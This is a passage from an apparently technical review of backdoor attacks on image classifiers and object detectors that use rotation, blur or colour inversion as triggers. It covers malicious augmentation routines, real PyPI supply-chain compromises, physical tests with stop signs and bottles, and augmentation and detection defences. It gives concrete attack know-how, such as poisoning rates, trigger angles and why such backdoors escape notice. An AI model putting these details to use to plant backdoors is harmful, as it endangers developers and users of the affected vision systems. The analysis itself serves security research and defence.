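Comparing labels is the easiest check to automate. For a rotation, a single mismatch is enough to reject the routine. Checking by eye is slower. If the routine transforms 10% of the images in a ten-class dataset, about 9% of the images will have a wrong label. A developer who views 20 random images beside their labels then has a 15% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones, and with 50 images the chance is under 1%. If the routine transforms only 1% of the images, a sample of 50 will contain no wrong labels about 64% of the time.

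Mismatches between images and labels don't show that a CutMix routine is malicious, since the genuine method produces them too. To detect tampering, the developer would have to recompute each label from the two source images and their shares of the area, which requires a record of what the routine combined.

Adding up the labels by class is less work. Genuine CutMix takes both pieces from the same dataset, so over an epoch each class should keep roughly its original share of the total. If a malicious routine labels 10% of the images in a balanced ten-class set as class 0, that class ends up with 19% of the total instead of 10%. At a rate of 1%, its share would be 10.9%. That still stands out in a dataset of 50,000 images, where chance would typically move the share by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

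The AugMix version is the easiest to detect by reading the code, because it trains its own stand-in model and runs an optimisation loop, neither of which random augmentation requires. Rance and colleagues note that the search also takes a noticeable amount of time. The class-specific distortion needs only a few extra lines, but they use the label to decide how to alter the image, which ordinary rotation or blur doesn't need to do.

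The simple, AugMix and class-specific attacks all need the labels, so a developer can block them as described by giving outside augmentation code only the pixels. This precaution works even if nobody spots a suspicious line of code. It doesn't help with CutMix, which legitimately needs labels, or with the GAN, which recognises the digit 1 by itself.

Inspecting the GAN's code would not reveal the attack, because the code is ordinary and the malicious behaviour is stored in the generator's weights. Viewing the output would reveal zeros labelled "1", but Rance and colleagues doubt that many developers would look, since generated images usually go straight to the classifier.

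### What attackers have done to real packages

These attacks all assume that someone can get malicious code or weights into a developer's training software. Attackers have repeatedly managed to get malicious code in, mostly through PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

The case closest to image classification is an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used library for detecting and classifying objects in pictures. An attacker published four malicious releases of the library between 4 and 7 December 2024. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found that three of them installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The fourth sent out the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. In the earliest releases, the attacker edited the file that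 defines the library's image models. An augmentation backdoor would need about that much access, but Schulz and colleagues found no sign of a malicious model.

The case also shows that inspection has to cover the package actually installed. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traced the first two releases to a poisoned cache in the project's automated build system. The attacker uploaded the other two directly to PyPI with an old access token. The later changes never appeared in the public repository, so a developer who read the source there would have found nothing. PyPI recommends recording a checksum for each package, which lets a developer confirm that the version they install is the one they examined.

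Other attackers have mostly gone after credentials:

- In December 2022 someone registered a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch. According to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, people who downloaded PyTorch's nightly test version over five days received a copy that uploaded data from their systems.
- LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, carried malware that stole credentials and files. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked it.
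- Two releases of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, contained what appeared to be code for harvesting credentials. The maintainers' notice of 30 April 2026, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, told users to replace every key that might have leaked.
- LiteLLM suffered another attack that autumn. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that hackers had used stolen GitHub access tokens to publish malicious packages.
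- On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents that stole cloud credentials. The toolkit itself went on working normally, as Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains.

PyTorch Lightning matters most here because it runs the training. An attacker who can publish a release of such a framework could alter the data before it reaches the model, though this attacker apparently chose to steal passwords instead.

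News reports and package advisories up to December 2026 don't appear to contain a confirmed augmentation backdoor outside research. The closest entry is in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Imgaug package* (2026), which describes a flaw in the imgaug augmentation library that could let an attacker run code by feeding it malicious data. The flaw is a programming mistake, and nothing suggests that anyone planted it or used it to tamper with training.

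The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The Ultralytics miner was discovered partly because Google's Colab service banned users whose accounts were suddenly running it. Malware that steals credentials has to send them out of the computer, which creates network traffic that security companies watch for. A routine that mislabels some rotated images would cause neither account bans nor that kind of traffic. It could stay in a package for months, and after someone removed it, the models already trained with it would keep their backdoors.

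This difference would also make a usual precaution less effective. PyPI advises developers to wait a few days before installing a new release, so that others have time to find malware in it. A three-day delay would have protected them from the LiteLLM release that PyPI blocked within hours. It would do much less against an augmentation backdoor, unless somebody examined the routine's labels or code during that time.

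Attackers may also have little reason to use augmentation backdoors. Stolen credentials are useful immediately, while an augmentation backdoor is useful only if a victim trains a model with the altered code, deploys it and accepts pictures that the attacker can influence. IEEE Spectrum reported that researchers had similarly shown that datasets collected from the web were easy to poison, but had found no evidence that anyone had done it. One of the researchers, Florian Tramèr, suggested that the incentive might not yet be big enough.

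## Trials with real objects and cameras

Rotating a picture of a road sign in software also tilts the sky and trees behind it, but turning the sign itself leaves the background upright. If a model had learned to respond to the tilted background, it would classify the turned sign correctly and the attack would fail. Only a physical trial can rule this out. Cameras also add differences in distance, light and focus, and Abbasi and colleagues note that physical triggers such as stickers and sunglasses are sensitive to viewpoint and image quality.

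### A real stop sign

Wu and colleagues turned a real stop sign to four angles outdoors, using a levelling app on a phone taped to it. They took 30 photographs at each angle against the same background. They then ran the models from their digital tests, which had trained only on pictures rotated by software, on these photographs. All of them had a clean accuracy of 100% in this trial. The table shows the percentage of photographs of the tilted sign that the models classified as "speed limit 20".

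| Source of poisoned images | Poisoning rate | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | 0.01% | 0.00 | 60.00 | 69.99 | 55.55 |
| Stop signs only | 0.025% | 24.44 | 71.11 | 89.99 | 85.55 |
| Stop signs only | 0.05% | 52.22 | 87.77 | 94.44 | 87.77 |
| Many types of sign | 0.3% | 1.11 | 36.66 | 65.55 | 75.55 |
| Many types of sign | 1% | 14.44 | 64.44 | 93.33 | 94.44 |
| Many types of sign | 3% | 48.88 | 88.88 | 96.66 | 97.77 |

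At 45°, the real sign set off the backdoor at least as often as digital rotation had. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned little from the background, which seems right for large angles. The training pictures were also cropped closely around the signs, so there was little background to learn from.

At 15° the success rates were 14 to 43 percentage points lower than in the digital tests. Wu and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions affect small rotations more. One possible cause is camera tilt. The app measured the sign's angle from the vertical, but the trigger depends on the sign's angle within the frame, so holding the camera a few degrees off level changes it. That hardly matters at 45°, but at 15° it could make the sign look almost upright. The models trained on small tilts may also have relied more on the background. Photographing an upright sign with a tilted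 camera would have helped separate these explanations, because the background would have tilted too.

All the rates are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the researchers tested three models on the same 30 photographs. The 94.44% would then be 85 out of 90, and the 97.77% would be 88. These results come from one sign in one place, so they can't show how the attack would work on another sign, at night, or in the rain. They also aren't directly comparable with the digital results, which cover all 43 types of sign.

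The trial has no success rate for an unpoisoned model. The weakest backdoors partly substitute for one at 15°, where each gave the target label to at most one of the 90, so a small tilt evidently doesn't lead to "speed limit 20" by itself. There is no such check for the larger angles, though it would be odd for a clean model's mistakes to fall so consistently on one label.

Other triggers have transferred less well from software to real objects. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, cites work by Doan and colleagues in which attacks with synthetic triggers generalised poorly to real traffic signs. Rotation may transfer better because turning a sign by 45° changes its image in much the same way whether software or a person does it. A printed sticker has to match a pattern in the model's training data, and its colour changes with the light.

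### Compression, noise and blur

A photograph often loses quality before it reaches a classifier. To test the effect of this, Wu and colleagues degraded their stop-sign photographs with software, following the method of *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which used earrings and other physical objects as triggers for face recognition. They used the models with 0.05% poisoning, in which all the poisoned images were stop signs.

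The attack success rate fell by no more than about 10% when the researchers lowered the JPEG quality setting from 100 to 10 and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3. Gaussian blur had a larger effect, reducing the success rate by about 30% as the blur window, the square of pixels that the software averages, grew to about 10 pixels across. The rate then stayed level up to a window of 43 pixels.

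Wu and colleagues take this levelling off as a sign that the attack may survive even stronger blur, but the software could have caused it. The strength of a Gaussian blur depends mainly on σ, the width of its bell curve, and the paper gives only the window size. If σ stayed fixed, widening the window beyond about 6σ would add almost no blur. PyTorch's standard blur function, for example, keeps σ at 2 pixels or less unless the user changes it, so windows wider than about 12 pixels would all give nearly the same picture.

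### Making a detector mislabel or miss a bottle

An object detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must draw a box around each object in a scene as well as label it. Wu and colleagues attacked the detector YOLO-R, which they trained on about 16,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object. They cut bottles out of other photographs, rotated them and pasted them into the training images. Only the bottle is tilted in these images, so they are closer to photographs of a real rotated object than the poisoned sign pictures were.

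The trials covered two attacks. In the mislabelling attack, the pasted bottle has a correctly placed box labelled "person", and the detector is meant to learn to classify tilted bottles as people. In the hiding attack, the pasted bottle has no box, so the detector learns to treat a tilted bottle as background. An attacker who can alter the images but not the labels could still carry out the hiding attack, because it leaves the existing labels unchanged.

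The researchers used three measures:

- Average precision describes the detector's general performance on ordinary test photographs. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box sufficiently. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it has to be at least 0.5.
- Clean data recall is the share of upright pasted bottles that the detector finds and labels correctly.
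- Attack success is the share of tilted pasted bottles that the detector labels "person", or fails to detect in the hiding attack.

An unpoisoned detector also misses many tilted bottles, so the hiding results need to be compared with a baseline. All figures are percentages, with the poisoning rate in brackets.

| Bottle's angle | Missed by unpoisoned detector | Missed after hiding attack (1%) | Missed after hiding attack (5%) | Labelled "person" after mislabelling attack (1%) | Labelled "person" after mislabelling attack (5%) |
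|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 36.4 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| 30° | 49.1 | 92.0 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| 45° | 59.3 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| 90° | 79.7 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 98.6 |

At 90°, the hiding attack with 1% poisoning appears to succeed 94.9% of the time, but the detector would have missed about four fifths of the bottles even without the backdoor. The backdoor raised the miss rate by only 15.2 percentage points at 90°, compared with 48.1 at 15°. Still, at every angle the detector found far fewer bottles with the backdoor than without it. The share it found fell by about three quarters at both 90° (from 20.3% to 5.1%) and 15° (from 63.6% to 15.5%).

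The mislabelling results are more impressive because an unpoisoned detector is unlikely to call a bottle a person. At 90°, the backdoored detector put a "person" box around nearly all the bottles, including many that the unpoisoned detector would have missed.

The 15° trigger again made the detector miss more upright objects. The unpoisoned detector found 85.7% of upright pasted bottles. After the mislabelling attack, this fell to 69.0% with 1% poisoning and 58.3% with 5%, and the hiding attack had much the same effect. With larger angles, the rate never fell by more than 2.6 points.

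However, average precision did not fall with any of the triggers. If the detector had become that much worse at finding ordinary bottles, its average over 20 kinds of object should have dropped by about a point. Perhaps it had partly learned to associate the false labels with the cut-and-paste look of the added bottles, which the ordinary test photographs lack.

### A bottle on video

Wu and colleagues then filmed a real bottle that was not in the training data. With the mislabelling backdoor, the detector classified the tilted bottle as a person with more than 80% confidence. With the hiding backdoor, its confidence score for a bottle fell below the 50% needed to draw a box. The real bottle had no pasted edges, so the backdoor can work without them.

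The demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often, since the paper gives no success rate or number of frames for the video. The hiding demonstration is the weaker of the two, because an unpoisoned detector already missed between a third and four fifths of tilted bottles in the digital test. Convincing evidence would require running an unpoisoned detector on the same bottle.

The stated poisoning rate of 0.01% is also doubtful, since it would mean only one or two poisoned pictures. The actual rate was probably 1%. Elsewhere the paper reports identical detection results under both rates.

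### Signs photographed with a phone

*BATT* tested its attack on real traffic signs, photographed at several angles with an iPhone. A model with a 16° trigger classified every sign at that angle as "speed limit 30" and every sign at the other angles correctly. The paper doesn't give the number of signs or photographs.

This looks much better than the 15° results for the stop sign. The correctly labelled smaller tilts in the training data could explain the difference, but a perfect score on an unknown number of photographs is weak evidence for this explanation.

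The paper describes photographs "taken by a camera with different angles", which could mean that the researchers turned either the signs or the phone. Turning the phone is easier when a sign is on a post, but it also tilts the background. If they turned the phone, the photographs test whether the backdoor works with a real camera, but not whether it works when only the sign is tilted. This matters to an attacker who has access to the sign but not to the camera in a passing car.

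### How far a few objects can take the argument

Physical tests of other triggers have been much larger. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) used about 11,800 images and video frames to study T-shirts and hats that make a detector miss the person near them. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger and filmed nine videos with 17,100 frames. Six of them covered lighting from indoor to strong sun, distances from 1 to 17 metres and views from all sides.

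A large frame count can make a study look more thorough than it is. At 60 frames a second, 17,100 frames is less than five minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The more useful difference is that Zhao and colleagues varied the conditions and measured false alarms. Their backdoors activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames without the trigger, averaged over three videos, and in 11% for the worst combination of video and model.

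Nobody has published a comparable false-alarm rate for rotation with real objects. Measuring one for road signs would mean photographing signs that have been knocked crooked or that a car's camera sees at an odd angle. The existing trials show that a backdoor planted with digital rotations can respond to a real tilted object, but they provide almost no evidence of how reliably it would do so in traffic.

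Zhao and colleagues point out that the attack is also limited by the object, since few kinds can be rotated like this in the real world. A bottle can, but a car at 45° would be very unusual. A stop sign can be turned too, though other people would see it. *FIGhost* (2025), which used fluorescent ink as a trigger on traffic signs, describes two drawbacks of ordinary physical triggers that also apply to a tilted sign. The trigger affects every target once it is in place, and someone has to come back to remove it.

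### Why blur and inversion are harder in front of a camera

Wu and colleagues chose rotation because an attacker can apply it to the object alone, whereas most other transforms also require control of the camera. For instance, a sign's apparent size changes as a car approaches, while its tilt stays roughly the same.

Blur usually arises in the camera. *RealX3D* (2025), a collection of deliberately degraded photographs, includes scenes that normally called for a focus of 3 to 5 metres but were shot with the lens set to 0.6 metres for mild blur and 0.4 for strong. An attacker who can only touch a road sign cannot control the camera's focus. Digital Gaussian blur also treats the whole picture alike, whereas a wrongly focused lens can leave the foreground sharp and the background soft, and movement smears a picture along the direction of travel.

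Motion blur is also hard to produce on demand. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that it is difficult to control the movement precisely without a high-precision robot arm. An outsider can sometimes cause blur from a distance. In *TPatch* (2024), sound waves disturbed the motion sensors that a camera uses to steady its picture. The blur activated a specially designed printed patch rather than a backdoor.

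Inversion is harder still, because it has to make the darkest parts of a scene the brightest. A coloured filter over the lens only removes light, so it can't brighten black areas. An attacker could paint a stop sign cyan, but the sky and road around it would keep their normal colours.

Filters can change colour less drastically than inversion does. In *Kaleidoscope*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used red, green and blue filter operations as a trigger and reported more than 84% success in physical tests under different lighting and camera angles. These tests are the closest physical equivalent of the colour transforms, but they are weak evidence about inversion.

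### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

No physical test from these two years appears to have used rotation, blur or inversion of the picture as the trigger. Researchers have mostly used ordinary objects and their arrangement. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, shown in the training data from several sides and at many sizes and positions. *Phantom* uses physical interactions between objects to make detectors locate objects wrongly, mislabel them or miss them.

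*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing rotation as a trigger. It planted a backdoor in a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The trigger was an upside-down cup somewhere in the scene, and the attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task. In simulation, it succeeded nearly every time with the cup upside down but only about 10% of the time with the cup upright or on its side. The model had therefore learned to respond to more than the presence of a cup. It may not have learned to respond to rotation itself, because an upside-down cup also shows its base where the opening would be.

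An and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with triggers such as an open drawer or a lid on a cup. They write that the robot consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no success rates. They do not list the upside-down cup among the triggers for these trials.

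## Tests of augmentation as a countermeasure

Developers can randomly alter images, during training or just before classification, with little effort and without knowing the trigger. This often disables triggers that are small patches. Rotation triggers are harder to disable this way because most alterations leave a tilted object tilted. Training on correctly labelled tilted images helps, but mainly at the angles those images cover.

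### Altering the test image

A patch backdoor usually depends on the patch appearing where it did during training. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 models to respond to a black-and-grey square three pixels wide. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, attack success fell from 100% to below 50%.

A defender who doesn't know where the patch is can still move it by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tried either flipping each test image left to right or shrinking it by four pixels and padding the edges with black. On a ResNet-34, flipping cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.6%. Shrinking cut the success rate to 1.5% and clean accuracy to 91.4%. Flipping didn't stop a symmetric trigger, which still succeeded 98.8% of the time.

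Both defences rely on the model having seen the patch in only one position during training. When the poisoned training images had varied in the same ways, the patch triggered the backdoor 100% of the time under either defence. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), the same group photographed printed pictures from near and far, and only the backdoor trained with this variation worked.

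Later results for shrinking and padding were much worse. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tested this defense against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate was still 39.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 69.6%. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell to 8.2%.

Their own method shrinks the picture and then enlarges it with a network trained to restore detail. If the model's answer doesn't change, a second stage filters out bands of fine or coarse detail. On CIFAR-10 this reduced average attack success to 7.2%, with clean accuracy at 88.2%. Attack success was 5.2% for the slight warp and 1.3% for reduced colour depth, so such treatment can defeat triggers that cover the whole image. Those two triggers depend on very fine detail, which resizing tends to destroy. Blur can also destroy a fine added pattern. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a Gaussian blur with a σ of 0.5 pixels left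 an attack on CIFAR-10 at 95.97% success, but a σ of 1 pixel reduced it to 0.67%.

None of the ten attacks that Miah and Bi tested used rotation, strong blur or inversion. Resizing would probably not remove these triggers, because a sign tilted by 45 degrees is still tilted after being shrunk and enlarged, and an inverted image is still inverted. The nearest evidence comes from *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), which used a prominent natural feature of the images as the trigger. Randomly shifting colours and reducing their number weakened an ordinary patch attack, but the attack using the natural feature still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on CIFAR-10.

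In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) evaluated 71 augmentation functions and selected six for their defence. It retrains a suspect model for a few epochs on augmented clean images, then alters each test image before classification. This greatly reduced the success of eight attacks, including some with faint patterns across the whole image. They excluded triggers that are part of the scene, such as a pair of glasses or a green car, because these differ fundamentally from added patterns. A road sign turned by hand seems closer to these excluded triggers.

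### Cutting up the training images

Augmentation can also stop a model from learning a patch as a trigger. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues put a four-pixel-wide patch on CIFAR-10 images of the target class, then trained a ResNet-18 with different kinds of augmentation. CutMix, the cut-and-paste method, worked best. Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels, helped less.

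| Augmentation | Attack success, all target-class images patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 10% of them patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 85 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixup | 100 | 85 | 42 | 95 |
| CutMix | 36 | 94 | 23 | 95 |

Borgnia and colleagues explain that CutMix can cut the patch apart, whereas mixup leaves it whole but fainter. CutMix also raised clean accuracy by nine points in the harsher test, probably because the attack had lowered it. If every training picture of a truck has a patch, the model can learn to recognise the patch instead of the truck. A model that recognised 94% of the other nine classes and no unpatched trucks would score about 85%, which is what the undefended model scored.

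Cutting up a rotated photograph is less likely to help, since each piece is still tilted. Borgnia and colleagues did not test rotation as a trigger.

### Can a later transform undo the trigger?

Rance and colleagues argue that augmentation will probably work less well against their attack than against patches, because a transform applied after the malicious one doesn't remove it. They did not test this directly, but they trained their CIFAR models with random left-right flips and shifts, and attacks using rotation, blur or inversion still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. This supports their argument as it applies to flips and shifts, neither of which makes a tilted or blurred picture look ordinary.

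The argument doesn't hold in every case. A second colour inversion restores the original picture exactly, and a second rotation can turn a tilted picture upright. A later transform that doesn't cancel the first can still counteract the false labels by producing correctly labelled images that look like the triggered ones.

### Training on rotated signs and faces

Wu and colleagues tested rotation augmentation by using PyTorch's standard function to rotate every training image by a random angle of up to 15, 30 or 45 degrees in either direction. They chose these ranges after finding that none of the benchmark models they surveyed used rotation augmentation, and that the augmentation methods they surveyed rotated images by no more than 30 degrees. The function does not distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, so the poisoned images received this random rotation in addition to their trigger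 rotation. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for four trigger angles.

| Poisoned images | Augmentation | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many types of sign, 1% | None | 57.69 | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 |
| | ±15° | 1.09 | 59.54 | 82.42 | 82.23 |
| | ±30° | 0.69 | 0.98 | 52.05 | 82.28 |
| | ±45° | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 73.61 |
| Stop signs only, 0.025% | None | 57.03 | 73.08 | 79.01 | 86.29 |
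| | ±15° | 0.00 | 65.92 | 85.92 | 89.62 |
| | ±30° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 72.59 | 97.40 |
| | ±45° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 93.70 |
| Many faces (VGGFace), 1% | None | 56.40 | 95.30 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
| | ±15° | 33.50 | 88.20 | 98.80 | 100.00 |
| | ±30° | 2.80 | 53.10 | 95.90 | 99.80 |
| | ±45° | 1.30 | 22.50 | 58.40 | 99.50 |

On signs, the attack almost never worked when the augmentation reached the trigger angle, and usually survived when it fell short. With ±45° augmentation, success with a 30° trigger dropped from 79.54% to 0.56%, but success with a 90° trigger dropped only to 73.61%. *BATT* fits the same pattern, as correctly labelled tilts of up to 10° didn't stop a 16° trigger.

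Augmentation that did not reach the trigger angle sometimes helped the attacker. With stop signs only, ±30° augmentation raised the success rate of the 90° trigger from 86.29% to 97.40%. The attacker had supplied only about ten poisoned signs, and augmentation showed the model each one at many angles around 90°, which may have made the trigger easier to learn.

The defence had very little effect on clean accuracy on signs. In the test with many types of sign, accuracy was between 97.18% and 97.84% with augmentation and between 97.08% and 97.60% without it.

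Faces followed the rule less closely. Even with ±45° augmentation, the 30° trigger succeeded 22.50% of the time and the 45° trigger 58.40%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The black corners that PyTorch's rotation function adds by default may be involved. A network could use them to estimate how far the software had rotated an image, and so work out whether the face was already tilted. It could then still distinguish the trigger within the augmented range, though it is unclear why this would happen with faces and not with signs.

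Tests on models that classify point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object, also suggest that augmentation has to match the trigger. *PointBA* (2021) describes a backdoor triggered by rotating the whole object, and rotation augmentation stopped it only when the rotation was about the z-axis. In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025), random rotations of up to 10 degrees about that axis greatly weakened the rotation trigger but hardly affected a trigger made by adding a small ball of points.

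### Where the vulnerable angles go

Wu and colleagues also tested their sign models at angles around the full circle, counting an angle as vulnerable if at least half the attacks succeeded. For the 30° trigger, ±45° augmentation moved the vulnerable range from 25–45° to 65–80°. The attack no longer worked at the attacker's planned angle, but it succeeded about 60% of the time at the most effective new angle. For the 90° trigger, the augmentation widened the range from 75–110° to 60–135°.

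The bell-curve model of rotation angles gives a rough check on these results, which Wu and colleagues did not make themselves. Angles spread evenly between −45° and 45° have a standard deviation of 90/√12, or about 26 degrees. The augmentation gives the poisoned images the same spread around the trigger angle β. With σ = 26° and a poisoning rate of 1%, the log-odds of the target label at the trigger angle are

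−4.60 + β²/(2 × 26²).

This model gives the target label a probability of about 2% at 30° and 80% at 90°, compared with measured success rates of 0.56% and 73.61%. The match is partly luck, because this probability is not a success rate. The model is also wrong about the angle to which the weakness moves. For the 30° trigger, it predicts that the target label overtakes the correct one only beyond about 118°, far above the measured 65°.

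Assuming that augmentation spreads the angles evenly gives a better prediction. After ±45° augmentation, clean signs lie between −45° and 45°, and signs with a 30° trigger lie between −15° and 75°. Where the two ranges overlap, clean signs outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1, so the model learns the correct labels. Between 45° and 75° there are almost no clean signs, so the model learns the false label. The change is gradual because some clean signs were already slightly tilted before augmentation. If those natural tilts have a standard deviation of 10°, the predicted switch to the false label comes at about 70°, close to the measured 65°.

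By the same reasoning, signs with a 90° trigger would fall between 45° and 135°, which fits the wider range that Wu and colleagues found. They give the same explanation for the widening. In a separate test, they rotated the training images by random angles drawn from a bell curve, and the most effective test angle rose as they widened the curve.

### Turning pictures all the way round

Augmentation can also rotate each training image by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction. The proportion of poisoned images is then the same at every angle, so the angle no longer helps predict the label. If 1% of the images are poisoned, their false labels act as random label noise at a rate of 1%. Wu and colleagues report that attack success fell to about 0% for every trigger angle in their classification tests.

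They argue that this usually reduces clean accuracy, especially on traffic signs, but they don't give a figure. The concern is reasonable because the meaning of some signs depends on their orientation. A keep-right sign has an arrow pointing down and to the right, and a quarter turn clockwise makes it a keep-left sign. A model that ignored rotation could not tell them apart. The loss of accuracy might be small for photographs of animals, since rotating the photograph doesn't change which animal it shows, but they don't test that.

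Full rotation augmentation also does not affect other triggers. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine a rotation with a patch, which rotation augmentation alone would not stop.

### Object detectors

Rotation augmentation gave much less protection to the detector that Wu and colleagues trained to mislabel or miss tilted bottles. The table compares no augmentation with ±45°, the strongest setting. All figures are percentages, and the "upright" columns show what share of upright pasted bottles the detector still found and labelled correctly after the mislabelling attack.

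| Bottle's angle | Labelled "person", none | Labelled "person", ±45° | Upright, none | Upright, ±45° | Missed after hiding attack, none | Missed after hiding attack, ±45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 99.0 | 94.2 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 |
| 30° | 99.1 | 96.2 | 85.2 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 61.6 |
| 45° | 99.2 | 95.8 | 86.0 | 65.5 | 92.1 | 76.6 |
| 90° | 94.2 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 87.9 |

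The paper reports a poisoning rate of 0.01% for these results, but matching rows elsewhere in the paper show that the rate was almost certainly 1%.

The mislabelling attack lost at most five points. The hiding attack lost more, but the poisoned detector still missed 58.7% of bottles tilted by 15°, compared with 36.4% for a detector trained without poisoning or augmentation. A fairer baseline would be an unpoisoned detector trained with the same augmentation, which might miss fewer tilted bottles. Augmentation also lowered average precision on ordinary photographs by about two points.

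Wu and colleagues think the defence fails because it rotates the whole picture, whereas the attack rotates only the bottle. If the defence rotates a photo of a kitchen by 20 degrees, a poisoned bottle still leans 15 degrees relative to the table, and the detector can learn that relative angle.

This can't be the full explanation. A detector that measured the relative angle well would easily find upright bottles, yet for the 15° trigger the share it found fell from 69.0% to 28.3%. Perhaps the augmentation made small tilts harder to detect, and the detector relied instead on the cut-and-paste look of the bottles, which was a reliable clue because every pasted bottle in its training data had the false label. Average precision with ±45° augmentation is consistent with this. It was 87.2% for the 15° trigger and 87.4% for the 90° trigger, so the first detector apparently recognised ordinary bottles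 about as well as the second.

A more suitable defence would be to rotate individual objects within the scene and keep their correct labels. Pasting in correctly labelled upright bottles as well would make the pasted look a less reliable clue. Wu and colleagues did not test either measure.

### Would it work for inversion and blur?

No published test appears to have trained a model with an inversion or blur backdoor on correctly labelled inverted or blurred images. For inversion, there is a strong theoretical reason to expect the defence to work. Suppose a malicious routine inverts a share p of the images and gives them the target label. The developer's own routine then inverts each image with probability q and leaves its label alone. An inverted image that reaches the model has the attacker's label with probability

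p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

Suppose an attacker inverts the colours of a fraction p of the training images and changes their labels, and augmentation then inverts each training image with probability q. If p is 10%, an inverted image has a 50% chance of being poisoned when q is 10%, but only a 10% chance when q is 50%. When q is 50%, images in their normal colours are equally likely to be poisoned, so inversion no longer helps the model predict the label. The attacker also can't switch to a stronger inversion, as they could switch to a larger angle with rotation.

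A real network would still have to learn to recognise inverted objects. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) trained a convolutional network on ordinary handwritten digits and on inverted digits from nine of the ten classes. The network then recognised 97.7% of the inverted digits in the remaining class, compared with 28.3% when the training data had no inverted images. A simpler network without convolutional layers scored 0% on the same inverted digits. Convolutional networks can therefore extend what they learn about inversion to classes they have never seen inverted, though none of these networks was trained on inverted images with false labels.

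The developer needs to keep ordinary images in the training data. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) reports that further training on inverted images alone made a network worse at recognising ordinary ones.

Blur is more like rotation because it comes in different strengths, but a second blur can't cancel the first. The squared widths of successive Gaussian blurs add up, so a blur with a σ of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 is equivalent to a single blur of 5. If the developer blurred images only up to the trigger's width, every poisoned image would end up at least as blurred as the most blurred clean one. The backdoor could then still work at stronger blurs, much as the 30° trigger moved to 65–80°. To prevent this, the developer would probably have to blur some clean images well beyond the trigger's strength, which they would have to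 guess.

Adding moderately blurred images to the training data seems to do little harm to accuracy on sharp ones. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016), further training on a mix of sharp and moderately out-of-focus ImageNet photographs slightly improved accuracy on sharp photographs. When all the training images had strong blur, that accuracy fell severely. Training on out-of-focus and sharp images also made the network slightly worse on motion blur, so a developer who trains against one kind of blur could leave another usable as a trigger.

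Training on one image transform may not make a network robust to another. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared a network fine-tuned on noisy images with one fine-tuned on blurred images, and each did poorly on the other's distortion. A developer who rotates training images should therefore not expect that to protect against a blur trigger.

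## Tests of methods for finding the backdoor

Rotation augmentation can weaken a backdoor without revealing whether there was one. Someone who has downloaded a finished model or has doubts about a dataset usually wants to know. Researchers have built many automated tools to detect backdoors, mostly designed for patch triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that every such tool depends on an assumption about the data or the attack. A rotation breaks several of the common assumptions. Detectors that analyze a model's weights or test it on filtered images have worked better on triggers that alter the whole image, but they also flag some clean models.

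### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse tries to rebuild the trigger from the finished model. For each class t, it searches for a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern Δ to put there, so that the model assigns the altered image

(1 − m) · x + m · Δ

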